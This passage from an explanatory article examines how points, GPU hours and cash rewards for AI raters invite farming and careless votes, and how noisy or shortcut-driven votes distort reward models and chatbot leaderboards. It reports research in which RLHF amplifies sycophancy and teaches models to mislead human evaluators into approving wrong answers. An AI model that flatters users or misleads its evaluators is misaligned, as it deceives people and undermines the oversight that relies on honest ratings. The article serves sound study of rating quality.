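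The company said it would rely on "altruism and fun" instead, to see what happened. It soon restored the hour for the top 2,000 raters in *New Style Refs and the return of free GPU hours*, which also announced new systems to detect bots and abuse. People who used bots or kept "mashing random buttons" could lose their accounts. Both announcements describe personalisation as still to come, so the halt and the return both happened before Midjourney introduced that feature in mid-2024.

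In its second announcement, the company did not explain why it brought the reward back. Too few people may have rated for fun, or the company may have had its bot detection ready. It asked people to take the ratings seriously, but also told them that ranking "goes fastest" with keyboard shortcuts or on a phone. Because the reward depended on volume, the advice about speed was probably more useful to anyone who wanted the hour.

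According to Midjourney's help page *Complete Tasks*, the top 2,000 raters of the day still earn an extra hour, which expires after 30 days. Surveys offer a guaranteed reward instead. Ratings from some image tasks help choose the pictures on the site's public Explore page, and ratings from others help adjust a new version of the model before its release.

### When raters train their own model

Personalisation gives Midjourney's users another reason to rate honestly. The company uses a person's choices to adapt the image generator to their taste, so someone who clicks at random may get worse images. According to SiliconANGLE's *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform* (2025), feedback on Yupp would also help to tailor later answers to the user's needs.

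At Midjourney, this incentive weakens as users rate more images. gwern felt that comparisons after about the first 400 did little to improve the personalised results. Another user, who had ranked about 2,000 images and skipped perhaps 30%, thought the feature had captured some of their tastes surprisingly well. Once raters are happy with their own model, the free hour may be their main reason to continue, and those who still want it have little to lose by clicking carelessly.

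gwern also complained that most of the pairs were uninformative. They might show a photograph of a swimsuit model and an abstract painting, which differ in so many ways that choosing one reveals little about what the rater liked. Many other choices were easy to predict. A choice that a model can already predict with 95% confidence supplies only about 0.29 bits of information on average, against one bit for an even choice. The leaderboard gave both the same credit.

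The site did use attention checks to catch careless clicking. gwern passed dozens of them, and found the first few acceptable but the later ones insulting. Some Stack Overflow reviewers had reacted the same way to their audits. A project that gave people fewer comparisons and chose the pairs better would need fewer checks.

The most worrying part of gwern's account is that, after many ratings, gwern had to make a deliberate effort not to choose the glossy, well-made but unoriginal image every time. This is one person's experience, and the same thing might happen without a reward. But a daily contest encourages people to keep rating after they have tired, when the easy choice is most tempting. Bot detection would not catch this, because the tired rater is a real person who isn't cheating, and the glossy image is a plausible choice.

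### Yupp's scratch cards

Yupp opened to the public in June 2025 with $33 million from investors led by a16z crypto, Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency arm. Users typed a request, saw answers from two or more AI models, chose the one they preferred and gave reasons. Yupp used the choices to rank models on a public leaderboard. It also sold anonymised feedback to AI companies, according to Tom's Guide's *This AI chatbot pays per prompt*.

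Each round of feedback earned a digital scratch card with a random number of credits, usually between 0 and 250, and streaks earned bonuses. A thousand credits were worth $1, and people could cash out up to $10 a day and $50 a month through services such as PayPal or in cryptocurrency. Requests also cost credits, so a user made a profit only if the cards paid more than the requests cost.

SiliconANGLE reports that better feedback earned more credits, so the cards didn't depend on chance alone. The reviewer at Tom's Guide noticed that selecting more feedback options seemed to bring larger rewards, but found the amounts too random to be sure. If this impression was right, the cards rewarded longer feedback as well as better feedback, since a user can tick an extra box without thinking.

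Randomness makes such patterns hard to confirm. If the amounts were spread evenly from 0 to 250, and ticking more boxes added 25 credits on average, a user would need about 67 cards with the extra ticks and another 67 without them before the difference stood out clearly from chance. This slows down anyone looking for a shortcut, and it also makes it hard for careful users to tell whether the site rewards their care.

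Users still have an incentive to hurry when rewards are random, because those who play often can expect to earn about the average per card. With the same even spread, that average is 12.5 cents, so a user reaches the daily limit after 80 cards. That takes four hours at three minutes a card, or 40 minutes at 30 seconds a card. These figures ignore the cost of requests, which would slow everyone down. The limits cap what one account can gain from rushing, but they also give a determined user a reason to open a second account.

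Most people earned little. The reviewer at Tom's Guide made $6 in about half an hour, but estimated the usual return at $1 to $5 an hour. A joining bonus may explain the gap. *Yupp.ai Review*, a user's account, says that the bonus is $5 and that earnings slowed sharply after the first cash-out.

### Signs of farming at Yupp

Farming means using many accounts or repetitive actions to collect online rewards. An anonymous handbook, *The Ultimate Guide to Contributing Value to Yupp.ai* (2025), appeared the day after the launch report and was written for "degens", slang for cryptocurrency speculators. It told readers to make 10 to 20 comparisons a day, always pick a winner and leave comments such as "Model A demonstrated greater factual accuracy". It also advised small weekly withdrawals, because forced volume "looks artificial", and suggested "well-maintained secondary accounts" for the referral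 bonus scheme.

The guide says it isn't about farming, and some of its advice would produce useful ratings. But a stock comment can fit almost any pair of answers, and a user who always picks a winner will invent a preference when the answers are equally good. The guide shows only that somebody saw an opportunity, not how many people followed the advice or whether it worked.

There is just as little evidence of filtering. The guide says Yupp's system filtered out superficial activity, and *Yupp.ai Review* says the site expected users to be "responsible" over time but didn't explain what this meant. The company may have kept the rule vague on purpose, as OpenAI's contractors did with suspicions of AI use, so that farmers couldn't work around it.

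In Yupp's launch announcement, quoted by SiliconANGLE, chief executive Pankaj Gupta said that feedback from one user "may or may not be reliable" but that data from millions would give powerful signals. However, pooling ratings doesn't help if the reward pushes users in the same direction.

The University of Waterloo's *Professor Jimmy Lin, AI researcher and Yupp chief scientist* (2025) reports that Yupp's evaluations of several models revealed strong user preferences for speed. The finding may be entirely genuine, since most people dislike waiting. But Yupp's users had another reason to like fast models, because a quicker answer meant a quicker scratch card. Yupp could have tested whether this mattered by comparing users who were cashing out with users who had reached their monthly limit and had nothing more to gain that month.

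Yupp closed in 2026, less than a year after its launch. According to TelecomLive's *A16z-backed Yupp AI shuts down operations; here is why*, Gupta blamed a failure to achieve strong product-market fit, meaning too few people wanted the product. In a statement quoted by Infinity Compliance, Gupta said it was best to acknowledge early what wasn't working, and that the company would return its remaining money to investors. Farming may have added to Yupp's costs, but nothing in Gupta's explanation suggests it caused the closure.

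### Rewards, reported abuse and missing measurements

The four projects asked for similar judgements but rewarded them differently.

| Project | What earned the reward | What people got | What the operators reported | How they responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Completed tasks, then approval from others | Points, levels and ranks | Possible automated entries | Lost points, the Trollboard, moderators |
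| AI Horde | Each rating | A higher place in the queue | Automatic ratings despite countermeasures | Captchas, stored details about raters |
| Midjourney | A place in the daily top 2,000 | One fast GPU hour | Extensive automation and abuse | A halt, then bot detection and bans |
| Yupp | Each round of feedback, partly at random | Up to about 25 cents a card | Doubts about any single user's reliability | Cash-out limits, pooled ratings |

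Reports of abuse match how easy the work was to automate more closely than they match the cash value of the reward. AI Horde accepted ratings directly from other software, and rating on Midjourney took only a click. OpenAssistant asked people to write many of the contributions, and Yupp charged credits for requests. AI Horde's operator complained of scripts although the kudos were free, while there is little public evidence of farming on Yupp, which paid real money. But operators who look for bots and talk about them will also appear to have more of them, so the comparison may partly reflect how openly each operator spoke.

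All the complaints were about fabrication, the easiest kind of gaming to notice. Nobody reported how many honest people hurried or chose the easy answer when they were tired. None of the four projects published a measured share of false ratings or compared how carefully people rated with and without the reward. The OpenAssistant researchers measured how a model trained on their rankings performed, but they had no rankings from people who earned no points for comparison.

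Some of these comparisons would have been easy to make. When Midjourney withdrew the free hour, it could have shown old pairs to the same people again and checked whether their choices became more consistent. Yupp's scratch cards were already close to an experiment, because chance decided much of each payment. The company could have compared how long users spent on their next comparison after large and small rewards.

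Outsiders can still examine AI Horde's ratings, because the published data link each score to a coded user. The 0-to-5 score for visible faults is a better test of care than the 1-to-10 score for beauty, because honest people disagree about beauty but most can see that a hand has seven fingers. A user whose fault scores bear no relation to anyone else's on the same images is probably not looking. The dataset also marks anonymous ratings. If anonymous raters couldn't collect kudos, outsiders could roughly compare their fault scores with those of raters who were able to, although vandals might also prefer to stay anonymous.

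## What score-driven ratings do to a trained model

AI Horde expected its many valid ratings to outweigh the false ones. That is reasonable if the false ones come from scripts that click at random, because random clicks favour no particular kind of answer. It fails if many raters take the same shortcut, such as picking the longer answer, because collecting more votes then repeats the error.

### From votes to scores

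The Bradley–Terry formula turns two reward scores into the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B. It also works backwards. If a share p of the votes goes to A, the scores that fit those votes best satisfy

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Statisticians call the right-hand side the log-odds. An even split gives a gap of 0, a share of 80% gives 1.39, and a share of 20% gives −1.39.

Most pairs of answers get only a few votes, and many get just one, so developers can't calculate the gap pair by pair. Instead they adjust the reward model to make its total loss on all the comparisons as small as possible. The loss on one comparison is

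loss = ln(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

The loss is 0.69 if the two answers have equal scores, 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points higher, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, also tried multiplying the loss by how strongly raters preferred the chosen answer, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". That raised the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two answers, from 91.5% to 92.7%. But the weighting also gives a careless "much better" three times the weight of a careless "slightly better".

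### Random votes and shared shortcuts

Suppose careful raters prefer response A to response B 80% of the time, but half of all votes are random. A then gets 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65% of the votes. The log-odds in favor of A fall from 1.39 to 0.62, so the reward model learns a mild preference for A instead of a clear one.

The project also needs more votes to be sure of the winner. If every vote is careful, the majority of seven votes is right 97% of the time. If half the votes are random, it takes about 35 to be right as often. By other measures of confidence, the number of votes needed rises four to six times. Even if Midjourney's rough guess of 50% abuse had meant that half its ratings were random, more votes could have made up for it.

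A rater who always clicks the answer on the left adds the same kind of noise if the project shuffles the positions, because answer A is then on the left half the time. In the data that Wang and colleagues collected, raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They may have favoured whichever answer they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers.

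Shared shortcuts are more dangerous because they can change which answer wins. Suppose careful raters choose the longer of two answers 40% of the time, and 30% of all votes go to the longer answer whatever it contains. The longer answer then gets 0.7 × 40% + 30% = 58% of the votes. The log-odds gap changes from −0.41 to +0.32, and collecting more votes only makes the wrong result look more certain.

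In this example, the order reverses once more than a sixth of the votes follow the shortcut. That threshold would fall to about 9% if careful raters chose the longer answer 45% of the time, and rise to 37.5% if they chose it 20% of the time. Close choices are the easiest to reverse, and they are also the ones where a shortcut is most useful to a hurried rater.

### How training amplifies the error

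A chatbot trained on these scores can favour long answers much more strongly than the raters did. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for an ideal version of the training:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores, and ∝ means the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. Suppose a chatbot starts out writing long and short answers equally often, and the reward model has learned the gaps from the length example.

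| Strength of training (β) | Long answers, careful votes only | Long answers, 30% shortcut votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 40% | 58% |
| 5 | 12% | 83% |
| 10 | 2% | 96% |

At a training strength of 1, the chatbot matches the split in the votes. At 10, it gives long answers almost every time, even if only a modest majority of votes favoured them. Random votes narrow the gap between the better and worse answers without changing which one leads, so developers can partly make up for them by training harder. But if the worse answer gets more votes, training harder makes the chatbot worse.

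Shapira and colleagues studied this effect in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They proved that light training makes a behaviour more common if answers that show it get higher rewards on average. To find out how often agreeing replies get higher rewards, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

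The researchers then had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, the chosen reply agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others. This supports the theory, although the formulas assume unlimited data and perfect training.

Training can also make later ratings worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answer was correct. RLHF made the model no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming problems. Developers usually collect new comparisons as the model changes, so hurried raters in later rounds may face errors that are harder to spot.

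### Experiments with scrambled labels

To test how much bad data a model can tolerate, researchers corrupt some of the votes on purpose. Some researchers replace votes with random ones, and others flip them. Flipping 25% of votes has the same effect on average as making 50% random, because half of the random votes match the original votes.

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) was an early test of how wrong preferences affect a trained model. The researchers used a large reward model as the source of correct preferences, corrupted some of them, and trained a small language model on the result. They measured how often its answers beat those it gave before training. When fewer than 30% of the preferences were wrong, each additional 10 percentage points of wrong preferences lowered the win rate by less than 10 points.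 Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at 45% but did harm at 50%, where the preferences were pure noise.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models also stayed fairly accurate until nearly all the votes were random. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.3% with the original votes, 80.4% with a quarter of them random, 75.7% with half and 72.2% with three-quarters. It fell to 53.2% when every vote was random. Accuracy fell less on safety questions than on reasoning and difficult chat.

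A developer who tracks only accuracy might miss damage to a reward model, though, because accuracy measures only which answer scores higher. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two reward models on data with 0% to 50% of the votes flipped. With 10% flipped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved when about 16% of votes were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

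Wu also found that the reward model's scores followed answer length more closely as the votes got noisier. The correlation rose from 0.16 with the original votes to 0.39 when half were flipped. Wu describes the model trained on the half-flipped votes as ordering answers by length, but a correlation of 0.39 is too weak to support that. Votes flipped at random favour neither long nor short answers, so the preference for length probably came from the model itself. Random votes may therefore push a reward model towards longer answers as well as weakening the signal, if it relies on length when it has little else to learn from.

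Flipping the 30% of votes on the closest pairs changed which answer the smaller model preferred in 40% of cases, almost as many as pure noise did. Flipping the 30% on the clearest pairs changed it in 23%. This suggests that mistakes on close pairs are especially harmful. Haste would rarely do as much damage, though, because Wu reversed every vote on the close pairs, while a hurried rater who tossed a coin on each would get about half of them right.

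Finally, Wu used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 requests. When scored by the model trained on the original votes, the answers chosen by the model trained on pure noise were no better than random picks. But the noise-trained model's own scores for its chosen answers kept rising as the number of candidates grew, so a developer watching those scores would have seen what looked like steady progress.

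Real data may already be quite noisy. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels are wrong in HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from Anthropic's early work. *RLTHF* (2025) describes how reversing the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that a model disagreed with produced better chatbots. The gap between 25% and 39% shows how uncertain such estimates are, and they also count sincere but unusual opinions as errors. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Anthropic banned a few people for very poor work but did not otherwise select workers by agreement or label quality.

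### Careless votes in chatbot rankings

Votes also determine public rankings of chatbots, where errors matter most between models of similar quality. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced some of 55,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, with random ones and tracked three of the 64 models. With 10% of the votes random, one model rose from 39th to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed 21st. All three appeared in relatively few comparisons, so their ranks were easy to change.

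Random votes moved one model up and another down, as expected from noise. But each of the three models that Zhao and colleagues tried to promote rose at least four places when they gave it 10% of the votes.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) shows that removing 0.003% of the votes can change which models lead a leaderboard. This is a worst case, since it depends on removing specific votes, but it means that a narrow lead is poor evidence that one model is better.

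Arena's visitors weren't voting for points, and Zhao and colleagues had no way to estimate how many voted carelessly. Disagreement between voters is poor evidence of carelessness, because careful raters disagree too. When Zhao and colleagues asked four motivated computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions with no time limit, the students' agreement scores ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers suggest comparing each user's overall ranking of the models instead, because people who disagree about single answers often agree about which models are better.

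### Length, confidence and flattery

A shortcut does the most harm when it favours lower-quality answers. Length is the best-known feature that raters tend to reward. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, found that the winning answers were systematically longer and that the preferred answers tended to do worse on measures of safety.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) reports a more direct test with legal writing. Researchers rewrote the weaker document in each of 300 pairs to reverse which was longer, then asked people to judge again. About 66% of the better document's original advantage over chance was associated with length. Some of this preference for length may be sound judgement, as a careful legal analysis often needs more words to cover unusual cases.

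Members of the public don't always favour longer answers, which did slightly worse in Prolific's comparison of 51 models. Prolific had AI models score each conversation for several qualities, then calculated how much each quality affected the odds of winning. The table shows how a one-standard-deviation advantage in each quality changes an otherwise even contest, after allowing for how good each model is overall.

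| Advantage in | Effect on the odds | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Achieving the user's goal | × 1.28 | 56% |
| Flattery and agreement | × 1.12 | 53% |
| Length | × 0.96 | 49% |
| Confidence that matches the evidence | × 0.91 | 48% |

People cared most about whether the answer did what they needed, but they also rewarded flattery and slightly penalised answers that admitted doubt. When overall quality is not controlled for, flattery appears to multiply the odds by 1.33. Prolific warns that a reward model trained on the pooled votes would learn this exaggerated preference for flattery.

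The difference over length may come from the setting. Prolific's participants talked to both models about their own concerns, so padding wasted their time. People comparing two finished documents may take length as a sign of thoroughness. Lambert considers length and formatting biases easier to detect and reduce in training than flattery. A program can count words, but recognising that an answer agrees too readily takes judgement.

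### Errors that raters make without points

None of these experiments used votes cast for points. They show what biased or careless votes do, but a project can get many such votes without a leaderboard. *compar:IA* (2026), written by the operators of the French government's chatbot comparison site of the same name, warns that some users may vote without reading both answers carefully, or judge by length, tone or formatting.

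de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded how people read when no points were at stake. They paid 300 people $3 each to complete a tutorial and compare ten pairs of answers. The text was blurred until the reader moved the mouse over it. People disproportionately skipped the later parts of answers, but they went back to reread something in 54% of comparisons. In only 1.9% did they uncover less than a tenth of the words. People who reread answers agreed with each other more, while those who took longer agreed less, probably because they were finding the choice difficult.

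The participants knew that the researchers were tracking their reading, and all had good records on the platform, so an ordinary pool may be less careful. A flat fee for ten comparisons also rewards finishing quickly. Even so, some people clearly skip the end of an answer without a leaderboard encouraging them to.

People can also fail to notice when a choice they have just made is switched. Wu asked 50 paid participants to compare answers and then explain their choices. On some trials, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as if they had chosen it, and participants missed 91% of these swaps. One participant chose an explanation of how Lucifer came to be associated with Venus, then praised the accuracy of the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet. This suggests that many choices rest on weak preferences, which a small reward could easily shift. It doesn't prove that the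 original choices were careless, since people quickly forget unfamiliar text.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that strained or distressed raters may come to favour certain kinds of answers. If a whole pool works under the same pressure, its ratings might shift in the same direction, and averaging won't remove that shift. They propose ways to test this but haven't measured it.

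To isolate the effect of points, a project would have to randomly assign raters to judge the same pairs with or without points. Suppose that careful raters would choose the longer answer 40% of the time, and that 10% of votes follow the length shortcut without points and 30% with them. The longer answer would get 46% of the votes without points and 58% with them. Points would then account for 12 of the 18 percentage points of error in the second group, and for the majority switching to the longer answer. A project that had only the second group could not tell how much of the error came from its scoring rule.

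Hurried raters are hard to identify from working times alone. *ResponseRank* (2025) shows that the time people take depends heavily on the length of the text, so a fair check would have to compare raters on texts of similar length. Even then, a quick decision may only mean that one answer was plainly better.

### Filtering out bad votes

The simplest remedy is to have several people rate each pair and discard the pairs on which they disagree. Wang and colleagues had three to five people rate each pair and kept the three most similar ratings. They removed 10% of tasks because these ratings were still far apart, and 22% because the ratings averaged out to roughly a tie. Agreement, on the same kind of scale that Zhao and colleagues used, rose from 0.49 to 0.88. Removing disagreements was bound to raise agreement, so the rise doesn't show that the remaining votes were right. The reward model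 they trained on the data reached the top of RewardBench in October 2024, but that doesn't show how much the filtering contributed.

Filtering by agreement removes random errors but can strengthen shared ones. The next table applies a strict filter to the earlier examples. Three people rate each pair independently, and the project keeps only unanimous results.

| Votes | Winner's share of all votes | Pairs kept | Winner's share of pairs kept |
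|---|---|---|---|
| Careful only | 80% | 52% | 98% |
| Half random | 65% | 32% | 86% |
| 30% always for the longer answer | 58% (wrong answer) | 27% | 72% (wrong answer) |

The filter repairs most of the damage from random votes. But when raters take the same shortcut, the filter turns a narrow majority for the wrong answer into a large one.

Projects can also filter preference pairs by a model's scores. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, kept pairs with a large difference in reward and got better reward models and chatbots. But if the scoring model already favours long answers, this filter will tend to keep the pairs that confirm its bias.

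Removing raters from the data risks excluding people with unusual opinions. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common methods for removing spammers on two datasets in which other checks had already identified the spammers, who made up 15% and 19% of the raters. The methods worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of raters. When they removed more, average ratings moved further from those of the genuine raters, because the methods were removing people who disagreed instead of spammers.

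Most of the spammers answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer rather than answer at random. A spammer who always gives the most popular answer will often agree with other raters, so a filter based on agreement may keep the spammer and remove a thoughtful dissenter. Fleisig and colleagues suggest adding evidence from outside the ratings, such as working times and gold questions.

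When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether a conversation was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who doesn't know which verdicts were right can't tell whether such a filter has removed noise or opinions.

*NUTMEG* (2025) presents a method that estimates separate answers for the majority and the minority, so minority raters who consistently disagree aren't counted as careless. In simulations, it recovered most of both groups' views, even though the minority supplied about a quarter as much data. But its accuracy for the minority fell by about 4% on average as spam rose from none to 25%. When an item has only a few minority raters, the method may also be unable to distinguish disagreement from spam.

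### Giving careful raters more weight

Instead of removing people, a developer can count some votes for more than others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes adding a reliability number b for each rater to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (r(A) − r(B))))

A rater with b = 0 chooses between the answers at random, and one with a large b nearly always picks the answer with the higher score. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) traces this way of modelling raters to Crowd-BT, a 2013 method that estimates how often each rater reports the opposite of the right answer.

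Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) tested a related method in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. Their program estimates the true preference on each pair and how often each rater reports it. It uses these rates to improve its preference estimates, then repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. Training gives more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree.

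On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests, this method raised one model's win rate from 43.7% to 46.6%. Dropping the votes that raters had marked as least confident raised it to 45.2%, so a much simpler method achieved more than half of the gain. The results varied with the model and the kind of training. One stronger model fell from 78.2% to 77.1%, while another rose from 6.1% to 26.1% in a case where ordinary training had gone badly wrong.

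Part of the benefit may come from discarding contested pairs. The method classed 29% of the pairs in one dataset as ties and left them out, compared with 12% under ordinary voting. It assumes that each pair has one true preference, so a rater with unusual taste will look unreliable.

A shared shortcut can easily mislead this kind of method. Suppose three raters in a pool of ten always pick the longer answer, and the other seven each pick it independently 40% of the time. When there is a clear majority, the shortcut-takers agree with it 79% of the time and a careful rater only 60%. A program that starts from the majority vote would therefore start by giving the careless raters more weight. Careful raters would do better on pairs where one answer is obviously superior, but the shortcut-takers would still have the advantage on close pairs.

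### Training that allows for errors

Robust training keeps all the votes and assumes that some are wrong. If each vote has a chance ε of being flipped, a developer can recover the original share from the observed one:

original share = (observed share − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

When half the votes are random, ε is 25%, and the correction changes the observed share of 65% to (0.65 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 80%, which is the true share. But if a developer treats the 30% of shortcut votes as random, ε is 15%, and the correction raises the longer answer's share from 58% to 61%, further from the true figure of 40%.

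*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) describes a more flexible approach, in which the chance of a flipped vote depends on the request and the two answers. This is more realistic because people make more mistakes on difficult pairs. A program could also learn to treat votes for much longer answers as less reliable, but the votes alone wouldn't be enough to determine whether raters took a shortcut or wanted more detail.

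General safeguards against overfitting may not protect a model from noisy votes. Gao, Alon and Metzler tried keeping the trained model closer to the original and randomly switching off parts of it during training. Neither reduced the harm, and both sometimes made the results worse. Removing low-confidence pairs worked better for some kinds of noise.

Developers who know which bias they face can correct for it directly. Shapira and colleagues proposed subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a user's false belief. They proved that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the result as little as possible. They didn't test how well the corrected chatbot would work, and the method needs a reliable way to detect both the false belief and the agreement. A similar penalty for length would be easy to apply but could penalize the thorough legal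 analysis along with the padding.

A developer needs evidence from outside the votes to decide how large a correction to make. In the length example, the developer could ask careful raters to judge a sample of the pairs again without a score or a time limit. If they chose the longer answer 40% of the time, compared with 58% in the original votes, the share of shortcut votes would be (0.58 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 30%. These raters need the same range of tastes as the original pool. Otherwise the developer may treat a sincere preference for detail as a shortcut and train it out of the model.
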